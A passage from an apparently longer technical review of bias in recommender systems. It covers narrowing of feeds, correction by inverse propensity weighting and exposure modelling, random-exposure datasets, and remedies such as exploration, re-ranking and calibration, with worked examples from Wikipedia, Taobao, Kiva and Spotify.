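The meaning of this fall is less clear. A recommender has almost no data on a new account, so it has to begin with a wide mix, and some narrowing is expected as it learns a person's tastes. Narrowing would be worrying if it continued after the system had had time to learn, or if the feed became narrower than the user's own interests. The second possibility is hard to test with an agent, which has only the interests its designers gave it. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) warns that simulated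 behaviour is often unrealistic and less diverse than that of real users. It also found that earlier audits were hard to reproduce and that their findings soon went out of date.

Real users of another short-video platform show a different pattern. *A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (2025) tracked how many categories people watched over seven days, relative to the median user. People who watched at least three videos a day showed no clear trend, while the range of those who watched fewer appeared to narrow steadily. If recommendations were narrowing what people watch, the heaviest users would be expected to narrow most. The lighter users' apparent narrowing may come from the comparison with the median, because someone who watches one or two videos a day will fall further behind as other users' lists of categories grow.

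### The case that recommenders widen discovery

Without a recommender, most people don't search a catalogue of thousands of items. They rely on bestseller lists, advertising, friends and their own habits, all of which favour what is already popular or familiar. People who worry about narrowing often overlook this and assume that users would explore widely on their own. A recommender with some data on a person's tastes can offer items that the person wouldn't have found in these other ways. The Netflix estimates support this view, since a home page of hits would reduce engagement by 12% and make viewing much more concentrated.

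*Recommender systems may enhance the discovery of novelties* (De Marzo, Gravino and Loreto, 2023) describes how recommenders could help people discover new songs. In the model, each person can reach only a limited set of songs, and playing a new one brings others within reach, much as hearing one jazz record might lead to more. Collaborative filtering connects people's sets, so if one listener has explored further than another, the system can recommend songs that the second could not yet have reached alone.

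The number of different songs a person has heard typically grows more slowly than the number of plays, following a pattern called Heaps' law:

different songs ≈ (number of plays)^β

A small change in the exponent β greatly changes how many different songs a listener hears. After 10,000 plays, a listener with a β of 0.5 would have heard about 100 different songs, and one with a β of 0.6 about 250. These values are illustrative, but collaborative filtering did raise β in the model's simulations, including when they used the real pattern of similarities among 128 Last.fm listeners. Matrix factorisation raised β equally, although listeners had heard fewer different songs at any given point.

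In the simplest version of the model, listeners discovered more but also became almost identical. Under matrix factorisation, they split into groups with different tastes. Faster discovery for individuals can therefore occur with either outcome, so an operator has to measure both how much each listener discovers and how much listeners differ from one another.

The model's comparison favours recommenders. Without one, each simulated listener explores alone, with no friends, radio or reviews, so only a recommender can pass on other people's discoveries. Real listeners have all of these other sources, which a recommender may partly replace. Holtz and colleagues cite an observational study of Spotify by Anderson and colleagues, which found that the music people chose for themselves was more varied than the music algorithms chose for them. Listeners whose habits became more varied over time had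 also moved away from algorithmic listening. This suggests that real listeners are more resourceful than the simulated ones, but it doesn't prove that algorithmic playlists narrowed their tastes, because people may turn to those playlists when they want something familiar.

The case for widening is strongest when recommendations are compared with a list of hits and judged by how many different items people reach. It is much weaker as an answer to discovery bias, because the new items can all be of the kind that the user's record already favours. Suppose a recommender doubles the number of unfamiliar biographies that Editor A finds each month, from 20 to 40, and 36 of the 40 are about men. Individual diversity has risen by any count of articles, but the share of women is still 10%. An auditor worried about a particular skew needs to measure variety along that dimension, such as the gender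 of the subjects or the countries they come from, and compare the result with a group whose recommendations don't depend on their history.

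## Correcting the inference for what users never saw

An operator who finds a skew can try to correct for it in the existing records, without changing what anyone sees. The first step is not to treat unclicked items as disliked. Statisticians describe these records as "missing not at random", meaning that whether a value is recorded depends on the value itself or on something related to it. If a server fault deleted a random tenth of all edits, the rest would still be a fair sample. But edits that never happened because the editor didn't find the article are not missing at random.

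Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, showed how misleading missing ratings can be. They built a table of how every viewer would rate every film, then revealed about 5% of it. Ratings of four or five stars were each 64 times as likely to be revealed as one-star ratings, which roughly reproduced the mix of ratings on a real film site.

They then used the revealed ratings to judge two faulty prediction methods that made equal numbers of mistakes. The first predicted five stars for some films that deserved one, and the second predicted five stars for some that deserved four.

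| Average error, in stars | One-star films rated five | Four-star films rated five |
|---|---|---|
| True error | 0.102 | 0.026 |
| Error on the revealed ratings | 0.011 | 0.173 |
| Error after correction | 0.102 | 0.026 |

The first method is actually four times as bad as the second, but it looks about 16 times as good on the revealed ratings because viewers so rarely rate the films it gets wrong. The correction in the last row removes the problem almost completely, although here the researchers knew exactly how likely each rating was to appear.

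Clicks don't record dislike, so many systems that need examples of it for training pick them from the unclicked items. In *Evidence Before Sampling*, Rajpal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) apply a stricter rule to a company's sales of nine business products. If the company offered a product and the customer didn't buy it within 30 days, they count that as a refusal. If the company never offered it, they treat the response as unknown unless customers with similar finances have a record of refusing that product. These inferred refusals were right 94.9% of the time in the company's data, but the researchers could check them only against customers who had received an offer, and those customers may differ from the rest.

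### Dividing by the chance of discovery

Inverse propensity weighting corrects for discovery directly. The propensity is the probability that the person discovered the item, and each action counts as one divided by that probability:

estimated number of items chosen = sum of 1 / P(discovered) over all recorded actions

Suppose an editor has probability p of coming across a particular article, and would choose it if they did. The article enters the log with probability p and is given a weight of 1/p when it does, so its average contribution is p × 1/p = 1, however hard it was to find.

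For the two editors with identical logs, the calculation gives:

| | Edits | P(discovered) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor A, men's biographies | 18 | 0.9 | 18 / 0.9 = 20 |
| Editor A, women's biographies | 2 | 0.1 | 2 / 0.1 = 20 |
| Editor B, men's biographies | 18 | 0.5 | 18 / 0.5 = 36 |
| Editor B, women's biographies | 2 | 0.5 | 2 / 0.5 = 4 |

These numbers estimate how many biographies each editor would work on after coming across all 100 of each kind, and they match each editor's real taste.

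Survey researchers were already using this method when Schnabel and colleagues applied it to ratings. Saito and colleagues extended it to clicks in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*. With clicks, the system trains on every item without a record of which unclicked ones the user saw. For a click with a propensity of 0.1, their training formula adds ten likes and subtracts nine dislikes. It subtracts the dislikes because, for every such click, there are on average nine similar items that the user would have liked but never found, and the formula counts those as dislikes.

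### Rare discoveries make the estimates unstable

If Editor A had edited one more biography of a woman, the estimate for women would have risen from 20 to 30. One more biography of a man would have raised the estimate for men by only about 1.1.

Saito and colleagues' analysis shows how quickly this instability grows. If θ is the probability of discovering an item and γ the probability of choosing it once discovered, the item adds this much variance to the estimate:

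variance = γ × (1/θ − γ)

For each biography of a woman, A has a θ of 0.1 and a γ of 0.2, so the variance is 0.2 × (10 − 0.2) = 1.96. Over 100 biographies, the standard deviation is 14, compared with about 4 for biographies of men. An editor exactly like A would have about a 13% chance of editing none of the 100 biographies of women, which would make the estimate zero.

Knowing the probabilities exactly doesn't solve this. In *When Category Means Move*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated a video service in which they set every probability. When the service rarely showed people certain kinds of video, weighting reduced 60,000 impressions to the equivalent of about 3,200 equally weighted ones. The weighted estimates of how categories compared were off by 0.052 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. A cruder method that only subtracted each user's average was off by 0.021, although it is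 biased in principle. Showing each user five times as many videos halved the error of the weighted estimates.

The usual remedy is clipping, which sets a minimum propensity and so limits the weights. With a minimum of 0.2, each edit A makes to a woman's biography counts as five instead of ten. The standard deviation falls from 14 to 7, but the average estimate falls from 20 to 10, so A now appears to prefer men by two to one. This is still much closer to the truth than the nine to one in the log.

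Whether clipping is worthwhile depends on the purpose of the estimate. For one editor, it slightly reduces the typical error, which combines bias and noise, from 14 to about 12. An auditor who averages over 100 editors like A would do better without clipping, because averaging reduces the unclipped estimate's noise to 1.4, but the clipped estimate would still be too low by 10.

Another remedy helps if the operator knows which items each person discovered. Schnabel and colleagues divide by the total weight of the discovered items instead of the number of items that exist. Suppose A, by luck, finds 15 biographies of women instead of ten and edits three. The basic method estimates 30, but the adjusted method divides 3 × 10 by 15 × 10 and still gives 20%, or 20 biographies. The adjusted method introduces a small bias, and it can't help if A finds none.

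### Estimating the probabilities

A system that chooses which advertisements to show can record its probability of choosing each one. Most other operators have to estimate propensities, often from popularity. Saito and colleagues divide an item's clicks by those of the most-clicked item and take the square root. If the most popular song has 10,000 clicks, a song with 100 gets a propensity of √0.01 = 0.1.

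Popularity reflects appeal as well as exposure, so this formula can treat a widely seen song that nobody likes as if few people had seen it. Some versions also produce "probabilities" above 1 and correct too strongly among popular items, according to *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025). That paper replaces the formula with a flatter curve. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (2026) blends each estimate with one for the whole collection.

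Neither change helps with Editors A and B, because a propensity based on popularity is the same for every user. Averaging the two editors' chances of discovery gives 0.7 for men's biographies and 0.3 for women's. Both editors would then get the same wrong estimates, about 26 and 7. Saito and colleagues acknowledge that one propensity per item may be too simple, since some people are much more active than others.

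### Estimating exposure and preference together

Liang and colleagues took a different approach in *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation*. Their model, ExpoMF, treats exposure as an unknown and infers it along with taste. In simplified form, if μ is the probability that a listener has come across a song and γ is the predicted probability of playing it if so, then:

P(came across it | did not play it) = μ(1 − γ) / (μ(1 − γ) + 1 − μ)

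Suppose μ is 0.5. If the model predicts that the listener would love the song, with a γ of 0.8, the probability that they came across it falls to 0.17, so the missing play is weak evidence of dislike. If γ is 0.1, the probability is 0.47, and the missing play is stronger evidence. The software re-estimates tastes using these probabilities as weights, then re-estimates exposure from the new tastes, and repeats both steps until its predictions stop improving.

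One listener in the data mostly played indie rock. The model estimated that she had probably not come across "Dog Days Are Over" by Florence and the Machine, but had probably passed over a Katy Perry hit of similar popularity. The Florence and the Machine song was therefore a good one to recommend, and she had in fact played it, but the researchers had hidden that play for testing.

Other information can improve the estimate of exposure. For example, we learn less about a New Yorker's taste from a restaurant they have never visited in Las Vegas than from one they have never visited in New York. On data from a service where scientists save papers, using the papers' topics to estimate exposure raised the share of hidden papers that ExpoMF placed in its top 20 from 13.9% to 14.4%. A standard method that gives all missing actions the same reduced weight found 12.8%. The two methods performed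 about equally on the other three datasets, though ExpoMF was slightly worse at predicting visits to places.

One way to test a recommender is to hide some of its users' actions and check whether the model can predict them. The hidden actions have the same discovery bias as the rest, so predicting them correctly doesn't show that the model has recovered the users' preferences.

The approach may fail for Editor A because it discounts missing actions most where it already predicts interest, as with a Radiohead fan's unplayed Radiohead songs. A has edited only two of the 100 biographies of women, so the model would predict little interest in the rest. With a μ of 0.5, it would estimate that A had seen and passed over about half of the other 98, when A had seen only eight of them.

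Saito and colleagues raise the related objection that ExpoMF learns less about rare items because it gives more weight to items that users have probably seen, which are mostly popular ones. In their test on songs that listeners rated at random, their weighted method scored 20.4% higher than ExpoMF on a standard measure of the top five recommendations. It also did better on the less popular half of the songs, except when they judged only the top recommendation.

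### Tests on randomly chosen items

An operator who shows people some items at random sets the probability of exposure and doesn't need to infer it. The operator can also use a small random sample to estimate the propensities in a larger ordinary log. Suppose listeners have rated an average of 5% of the songs each. If one-star ratings make up half of a random sample but only 10% of the ordinary ratings, the propensity for a one-star song is 0.05 × 0.10 / 0.50, or 1%.

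Researchers rely on a few public datasets of this kind:

| Dataset | Ordinary records | Random records |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! R3 | Over 300,000 ratings of songs that 15,400 users chose | 5,400 users each rated 10 random songs |
| Coat | 290 people each rated 24 coats they had explored in a mock online shop | The same people each rated 16 random coats |
| KuaiRand-Pure | Normal recommendations on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app | About 1.19 million pairings of 27,285 users with random videos |

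The KuaiRand figures come from *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation* (2026). Kuaishou occasionally replaced one video in a user's list with another drawn at random from a pool of 7,583.

Schnabel and colleagues introduced the Coat dataset and reported that weighting reduced the average squared error in predicting the random ratings from 1.891 to 0.989 on Yahoo! R3 and from 1.202 to 1.093 on Coat. For Yahoo! R3, they estimated the propensities with the help of 5% of the random ratings.

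Recent results are less encouraging. *ConAlign* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods by how often each ranked an item a user liked above one the user did not. Guessing would score 0.5. The table shows the results on random items.

| Method | Coat | Yahoo! R3 | KuaiRand-Pure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.665 | 0.646 | 0.562 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.674 | 0.644 | 0.542 |
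| Doubly robust | 0.684 | 0.645 | 0.466 |
| ConAlign | 0.686 | 0.684 | 0.637 |

Doubly robust methods combine weighting with predictions of the missing responses, so that either can correct for errors in the other. On KuaiRand-Pure, this approach did worse than guessing. ConAlign, the team's own method, trains one model on ordinary records and a second, built on top of the first, on records of randomly shown items. Much of its advantage may come from training on those random records.

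The researchers stood to benefit from the rival methods' weaker results, although they searched for the best settings for each method. They describe KuaiRand-Pure as having 1,000 users, so they may have used a smaller version than the one in the table of datasets.

The two sets of results for Yahoo! R3 are compatible because they measure different things. Schnabel and colleagues measured how close the predicted ratings were to the real ones. People mostly rate songs they like, so an uncorrected system predicts ratings that are too high for random songs. The study's propensities for Yahoo! R3 depended only on the star rating, so the correction could greatly reduce the error by lowering predictions overall. But lowering every prediction by the same amount doesn't change the order of the recommendations.

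Zhang, Lu and colleagues found the same pattern in KuaiRand. They compared logs of ordinary and random recommendations for the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos. On average, people watched 34% of a video's length when Kuaishou recommended it normally and 13% when it appeared at random. The category averages in the two logs differed by 0.194, but by only 0.049 after the researchers removed the difference in overall level. Adjusting for each user's average and using the overall level from the random log cut the 0.194 gap by 80% but the 0.049 gap by only 21%, and barely changed the ranking of categories.

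A simpler correction did better. The researchers used nine days of random data to measure the gap for each category separately, then applied those corrections to the following eight days. This reduced the average error from 0.185 to 0.025, while a single correction for all categories reduced it to 0.053. The result suggests that an operator with some recent random data should measure the skew for each kind of item instead of relying on a general formula. It doesn't show that the same corrections would last for months or work for individual users.

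Evidence from live services doesn't isolate the effect of weighting. Kuaishou, which now permanently inserts random videos at a low rate, tested ConAlign on 10% of its users. The number of categories in which users showed a sustained interest rose by 0.097%, and the number of daily users rose by 0.069%. Both gains were statistically significant but very small, and the test compared a whole new system with the old one. *USD* (2025) reports that click-through rates rose by 35.4% and 14.5% in two sections of the home page of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. That test also introduced a new way of selecting training examples, so its gains can't be credited to the correction for bias.

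### Where weighting fails

Platforms can't assign a probability to discoveries that happen elsewhere. Schnabel and colleagues give a friend's recommendation as an example of a hidden influence on which items people rate. The editor who looked up footballers during the World Cup final found them through the match, so Wikipedia had no propensity to divide by. If it estimated one from its own displays instead, it might give him a 5% chance of coming across each player. Each of his edits would then count as 20, and the correction would exaggerate an interest that the match had already inflated.

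Errors in the exposure model directly affect the estimate, because each item's contribution is multiplied by its true propensity divided by its estimated one. If an operator applied A's propensities to B, B's estimates would be 20 and 20. B would appear to have no preference, and the correction would replace the original bias with one in the opposite direction.

Schnabel and colleagues are more optimistic. They show that estimated propensities only need to be better than assuming that every item is equally likely to appear. In their simulations, even rough estimates beat no correction. But the simulations made the chance of seeing a rating depend only on its number of stars. The method for estimating propensities assumed this too, whereas a real operator can't be sure of having the right kind of model.

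One precaution is to try a range of propensities. If A's chance of finding a woman's biography could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.2, the estimate could range from 40 down to 10, and the operator can't tell which kind of biography A prefers. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) describes a method that trains the recommender on the worst case within such a range. Someone still has to decide how wide the range should be.

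The log of actions may also be incomplete, and dividing by the chance of discovery doesn't restore any actions it missed. Veenstra and Muñoz-Arias cite a comparison of two systems that measured the same collection of about 11,000 open-access books and chapters. One recorded 3.6 million downloads and the other 1.6 million, and they ranked the titles differently.

Weighting can't recover anything about items that a person had no chance of discovering. Such an item never produces an action to divide by its propensity, and the method requires every propensity to be above zero. Over 17 days, Kuaishou used random insertions to show 7,274 videos to the users in Zhang, Lu and colleagues' audit. Ordinary recommendations did not show 1,788 of these videos, about a quarter, to any of those users. Kuaishou learned what the users thought of those 1,788 videos only by showing them, because no reweighting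 of the ordinary log could reveal it.

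## Changing what users are shown

Kuaishou's random insertions are one of several remedies that change the recommendations themselves. An operator may want to learn what people would accept or to give neglected items more exposure immediately, and a method that does one well may do little for the other.

### Exploration on Taobao

The simplest form of exploration is to show people unfamiliar items at random. *From Waste to Discovery* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) compared a version of this with a more selective method on Taobao's short-video feed, which has tens of millions of daily users.

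Taobao treats a category as new to a user if the feed has not shown it to them in the past 15 days. Only 6.2% of the videos in the feed come from such categories. The definition is loose, because a category can count as new even if the user saw it in the feed three weeks ago or came across it elsewhere.

To fill the feed, Taobao gathers a pool of candidates for each user. A model called the ranker then scores hundreds of them by how likely the user is to engage, and only the top few appear. Taobao used to discard the rest. The selective method saves the 200 highest-scoring leftovers from each session for 30 days. At each request, it picks up to 1,000 of the saved items from categories that are new to the user and returns them to the pool, where the ranker scores them like any other candidate.

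| Videos added to the pool | New categories | Total video views |
|---|---|---|
| Random videos from new categories | +0.12% | −0.17% |
| High-scoring leftovers from one day | +0.55% | +0.02% |
| High-scoring leftovers from 30 days | +3.47% | +0.36% |

Only the 3.47% gain is statistically significant. With the 30-day method, the number of videos people watched to the end also rose by 2.62%, so the extra variety did not reduce engagement. Of the recycled videos that reached the feed, 85.9% were from new categories, and people watched them past a minimum length about as often as they did the average video.

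Fan and colleagues attribute the failure of the random videos to errors in the ranker, which learns almost entirely from videos that Taobao has already shown. If someone has no history with cooking videos, the ranker relies mostly on how other people respond to them. Most of those responses come from people who like cooking, so the ranker scores the videos too high for someone who has never shown an interest in cooking. In Taobao's logs, the ranker predicted 4% more clicks than people made in familiar categories and 15% more in new ones. When Taobao multiplied the scores of videos from new categories to give them more exposure, the excess rose to 24%. Picking the highest-scoring videos makes the problem worse, because the highest scores in a set of noisy estimates tend to be too high.

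A system that learns only from what it has shown users can overrate unfamiliar subjects, because it mostly showed them to people it predicted would like them. This is the opposite of the error with Editor A, whose missing edits looked like dislike.

However, the ranker's errors don't fully explain the result for random videos. A video from a new category should add to the count of new categories as soon as it appears, whether or not the user likes it. The count barely changed, so few random videos can have reached the screen. Familiar videos probably scored higher, even if the ranker overestimated the random ones. The test is therefore weak evidence of how people respond to random videos when they see them. It also measured the immediate effect on viewing, whereas random exposure is mainly useful for the information it provides, such as the records Kuaishou uses to correct its estimates.

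The selective method has the opposite weakness, because it can bring back only videos that the ranker already rates highly. If a ranker trained on Editor A's log gave low scores to biographies of women, a month of its best leftovers would mostly be biographies of men. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the method inherits the ranker's blind spots. The method also mainly helped the users Taobao had the most data on. On the study's scale, the share of new categories rose by 8.9 points among the most active users and not at all among the least active, who generate few leftovers.

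### Re-ranking and tolerance for variety

Re-ranking changes the order of a model's recommendations without changing their scores. The operator takes perhaps the 200 highest-scoring items and picks from them one at a time to build a shorter list, giving a bonus to items from under-represented groups. The SuggestBot experiment used a blunter method, reserving places for articles from such groups.

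In *Personalizing Fairness-aware Re-ranking*, Liu and Burke (2018) tried the method on lending records from Kiva, a non-profit site where people make small loans to entrepreneurs on low incomes. Part of Kiva's mission is to give every region equal access to capital. Their program adds a bonus to a loan if its region is not yet on the list. In their tests, the share of regions covered by the average list rose from 34% to about 70%, while ranking accuracy fell by 5%.

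Some lenders may welcome this variety more than others. Liu and Burke therefore multiplied the bonus by each person's "diversity tolerance", a measure of how evenly their past activity was spread. Sonboli, Eskandanian and colleagues (2020), in *Opportunistic Multi-aspect Fairness through Personalized Re-ranking*, refined the idea by measuring tolerance separately for each feature of an item:

tolerance for a feature = −(sum of p × ln p over the feature's values)

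Here p is the share of the person's past items that have a particular value. This is entropy, which Park used to measure the variety of news. Suppose someone has made three loans, all to women in Africa, for farming, health and clothing. Their tolerance is 0 for region and gender, but 1.10 for economic sector. The re-ranker would show this lender loans for education or in conflict zones, which Sonboli and colleagues use as examples of underfunded sectors, but it would still favour loans to women in Africa.

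Sonboli and colleagues tested this on the records of 4,005 Kiva lenders. They treated 23 countries and five loan purposes as under-represented because each accounted for less than 1% of the data. Before re-ranking, loans in these groups filled about 11% of the places in a list of ten.

| Loss of ranking accuracy | Share with the bonus only | Share with the bonus and tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.0% | 16.8% |
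| 2% | 15.1% | 20.1% |
| 3% | 17.0% | 22.8% |

Taking tolerance into account gave under-represented loans more places for the same loss of accuracy. Even so, at best a list of ten included only about two of these loans instead of one. For some countries, no version of the method helped, because the original model rarely included their loans in the 200 candidates, and re-ranking can't promote loans outside that set.

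The more serious problem is that the formula calculates tolerance from past behaviour. Editors A and B have identical logs, so both have a tolerance of 0.33 for the subject's gender, about half the maximum for two values, although only B prefers men. The World Cup editor, judged by his edits that evening, would have a tolerance of 0. A low tolerance can therefore reflect a narrow range of discoveries rather than a dislike of variety. The published tests would not reveal this, because they check each list against a hidden part of the same history.

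Houtti and colleagues recommend using methods like this one so that a recommender doesn't push away editors with a low tolerance for variety. But their example of the World Cup editor is a reason not to infer that tolerance from edits. It would be better to estimate it from how people respond when the system shows them something outside their usual range. This takes many suggestions, because an editor who accepts them at SuggestBot's ordinary rate of 2.0% would still have a 36% chance of ignoring 50 in a row, and about a 5% chance of ignoring 150. An operator could start by assuming that everyone has some tolerance and lower the estimate only as ignored suggestions accumulate.

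### Matching a person's past mix

Calibration aims to make the mix of items in the whole recommendation list match the mix in the user's history. If 70% of the films someone has played are romances and 30% are action films, about 70% of the recommendations should be romances. Steck proposed the method at Netflix in *Calibrated Recommendations* (2018), after showing that a recommender built for accuracy would tend to drop the action films.

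Suppose the system knows only that this person's choices split 70:30 between romance and action films. If it always predicts a romance, it will be right 70% of the time, compared with 58% if it predicts the two genres at random in those proportions. Knowing more about individual films does not necessarily change which genre it should recommend. In the MovieLens data, the most popular film in a genre was about 2.1 times as likely to be played as the tenth most popular, but this person is 2.33 times as likely to choose a romance as an action film. If the leading films in the two genres are equally popular within them, the tenth romance is still slightly more likely to be chosen than the top action film, so all ten recommendations will be romances.

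Steck's method builds a list that makes this quantity as large as possible:

(1 − λ) × total relevance − λ × mismatch

The mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of proportions. It is the sum of p × ln(p / q) over the genres, where p is a genre's share of the person's history and q is its share of the list. The divergence is especially sensitive to small interests. With two genres, if one makes up 2% of the history but 1% of the list, the divergence is about 20 times as large as if it made up 50% of the history and 49% of the list. The operator uses the setting λ to choose how much relevance to give up for a closer match.

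*Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey with the same main title, found that most later studies follow Steck's framework. In the loop equation, calibration replaces the rule that favours the leader with one that matches the proportions in the log. This stops the recommender from enlarging a skew but preserves any existing skew. Editor A would receive 18 biographies of men and two of women in every list of 20.

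Steck acknowledges that matching the past won't help someone escape a filter bubble, a narrow range of content that personalisation reinforces. He suggests blending the person's history with a second set of proportions that gives every genre some weight:

target = β × general mix + (1 − β) × past mix

If β is 0.25 and the general mix is half men and half women, the target for Editor A becomes 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20% women, or four biographies in 20. Steck also suggests using the average of all users' histories as the general mix. On Wikipedia this would bring back any skew that editors share, so choosing between an even mix and the average is partly a decision about what the encyclopedia should cover.

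The loop equation shows how much the blend could help. As before, suppose that 70% of the biographies an editor finds without help are about men, and that the editor is equally willing to work on biographies of men and women. The table gives the long-run share of men's biographies in the editor's log.

| Rule for recommendations | Adoption rate 0.5 | Adoption rate 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Favour the leader | 83% | 94% |
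| Match the past mix | 70% | 70% |
| Blend with an even mix (β = 0.25) | 66% | 60% |

An editor who relies heavily on recommendations is the most exposed to a bad rule, but also gains the most from a corrective one.

### Learning the mix at Spotify

Spotify has tested an alternative to matching each person's past mix of content. Its home page offers music, podcasts and audiobooks, but its records are overwhelmingly of music. According to Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits*, this makes it hard to work out the right balance for each person. They replaced the past mix with a contextual bandit, a program that tries different options, observes the results and learns which works best in which circumstances. It chooses a mix of music and podcasts for each visit based on the person's history and details such as the time of day and the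 device. In 1.5% of cases, it tries a different mix in order to learn.

In a live test, the control group's home page matched each person's listening mix over the previous 90 days. With the bandit, the rate at which people played the podcasts they were shown rose by 36.6%, the rate for all content by 3.93%, and total listening time by 1.28%. Spotify has used the system since March 2025.

The result shows that people's recent mix was not the best guide to what they would play, but it does not show that Spotify had uncovered a hidden taste for podcasts. The bandit also knew the time of day, so it could offer a podcast on the morning commute and music in the evening. Showing podcasts at better moments would raise the rate of plays per podcast shown, even if the page showed fewer of them. Feijer and colleagues did not separate the effect of timing from that of exploration.

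They also explored cautiously. They first chose the experimental mixes entirely at random, but many were so far from people's habits that few users responded. Choosing mixes close to each person's history produced more plays to learn from and a better model. This is sensible for a home page, but the system then learns least about the people whose history is furthest from what they would accept. Someone who has never come across a podcast they like will mostly be shown experimental mixes with few podcasts.

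### Whether the effects last

The Taobao and Spotify results are averages over the test period, so they don't show whether the gains grow or fade as the system retrains. Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach examined this question in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (2026), using a simulation with eight recommenders and four real datasets covering films, music and products. In each of 50 rounds, the software retrained the recommender and gave each simulated user 30 recommendations, and the user picked one.

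Holzleitner and colleagues tried two remedies: a re-ranker that promotes less popular items, and a form of calibration that matches recommendations to the popularity, rather than the genre, of the items a person has chosen. On a large set of film ratings, both kept reducing popularity bias throughout the 50 rounds, but the effect was noticeable only when the remedy had a weight of at least 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a sparse set of product ratings, the effect was sometimes very small, and in some cases the recommender's treatment of popular and less popular items grew less equal over time despite the remedy.

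These results probably overstate what would happen on a real platform. The simulated users pick at random from the list, so the items that the remedy promotes are as likely to enter the record as any others. Real users could ignore those items, and the next round of training would then make the recommender less likely to suggest them. The software also reapplied the remedy in every round, so the simulation shows that a remedy can keep working while it is switched on, but not that the improvement would last after it is switched off. The sleep-reminder campaign suggests that a brief change can have a lasting effect, but that effect was not the one the platform wanted.

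*Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024), another simulation study, suggests that the remedy can be simple. Its simulated users combined recommendations with their own rough idea of each item's quality and genre. Recommenders based on past consumption made users more alike, mainly by directing them to the same hits, but did little to widen any one person's range. Recommending the most popular items within each genre, instead of the most popular overall, significantly widened each person's range, but it also made people more alike because everyone was shown the same top items. A second method, which gave niche items more exposure, widened each person's range and made people less alike.

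A Wikipedia tool could borrow the simpler idea by suggesting the most-read articles that need work in each of several subjects. It would need no edit history, but someone would have to decide which subjects to list. If all biographies were in a single category, for example, most of the ones suggested would be about men.

### Asking people what they want

All of these methods infer what people want from what they do. A platform can also let people say what they want by choosing topics, adjusting a setting or describing their preferred feed in their own words. Editor A could then ask for more biographies of women without having to find and edit them first. Editor B could choose not to, and the recommender could give the two editors different recommendations.

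Asking users what interests them also has a discovery problem, because people can only request what occurs to them. The Vital Articles participant who had not thought of menstruation would not have typed it into a box either. A menu of topics helps more than an empty box, since people can recognise subjects they would not have thought of. But they can only recognise the topics that whoever writes the menu has included. If it offers "biography" as a single topic, an editor who selects it may still be shown mostly articles about men.

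People also don't always choose what they ask for, as Netflix found with its star ratings and Park found with readers' stated interests. Such gaps don't make the statements worthless. Someone who asks for science news may click on football because the front page carried mostly football. An operator could learn more by showing that person some science news and seeing whether they click on it.

Another approach is to let people choose which recommender they use. Holzleitner and colleagues describe a simulation by Buhayh and colleagues in which users could switch between a general recommender and one that specialised in a single niche genre. Both users with niche tastes and suppliers of niche items benefited. The simulated users switched according to how useful each recommender seemed to them, but real people may never open the settings page and so may stay with the default.

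SuggestBot's users show some signs of both tendencies. The request for a higher "temperature" was a request for this kind of control, yet only one editor opted out of the experiment. The others may have been content with the suggestions, or may not have read the message.

### How Wikipedia's tools choose articles

Wikipedia's suggestion tools have used several of these approaches. SuggestBot and the emails to French editors relied on edit history, whereas Suggested Edits chose tasks largely at random. Community lists, such as those of Women in Red and Vital Articles, are another source of suggestions. These lists don't depend on any individual's history, so they can suggest subjects that an editor's past edits wouldn't, but they can inherit their compilers' gaps.

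Listing content gaps or notifying people about them is often not enough to fill them. *Countering Underproduction of Peer Produced Goods* (Champion and Hill, 2025) cites a study by Ford and colleagues, who found that notifying existing contributors in general did not fill content gaps and recommended recruiting people with relevant expertise instead. This fits Wikimedia's mixed evidence on prompting people to edit articles about distant places.

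Champion and Hill studied a different kind of gap, in which an article is popular with readers but poor in quality. They compared each article's rank for popularity with its rank for quality, then followed more than 13,000 contributors, who had made over 42 million edits in total. As people gained experience, they tended to move towards editing popular articles of low quality. Even people who edited without an account, and so had little chance to build a reputation, showed this tendency.

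The shift is small, with experience explaining only about 0.3% of the variation in which articles an editor chooses within their own history. The study can't show why it happens. Editors may learn to notice poor articles or come to care more about what readers need. In either case, an editor's early record is an imperfect guide to their later work, and a recommender that keeps relying on it could slow their development.

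### Who sets the target

A recommender that learns from clicks or edits is trained to reproduce the choices in its records. Changing what it recommends means choosing a different target. At Taobao, staff use a dashboard to set how long a category must be absent before it counts as new. Kiva can base its choice on its published mission. Wikipedia's editors had never agreed on which topics were important, so Houtti and colleagues based their category on the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, a set of aims for reducing poverty and protecting the environment, though editors might have chosen differently.

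One reason to steer volunteers towards gaps is that Wikipedia's readers miss out on whatever its editors overlook. Editors have also said they want better balance. Houtti and colleagues cite earlier research which found that values strongly motivate people to contribute to Wikipedia, so suggestions that reflect those values could increase editing. In the SuggestBot experiment, steering changed what people worked on without a detectable fall in uptake.

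The case against a central target is that volunteers know best what they can do. Champion and Hill summarise the legal scholar Yochai Benkler's argument that people who choose their own tasks will match them well to their interests, knowledge and skills. A central target could disrupt this matching. Some articles may also be poor because they are hard to write, an objection Wikipedia's editors raised when Warncke-Wang and colleagues published their work on mismatches between quality and demand in 2015. An editor who spends an evening failing to find sources for a suggested article may be less willing to try the next one.

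The most serious worry is that people will leave, and the SuggestBot experiment is weaker evidence on this than on uptake. The analysis left out inactive editors, so anyone who stopped editing after receiving irrelevant suggestions would have dropped out of the data. Nothing in the results suggests that this happened, but the analysis could not have detected it.

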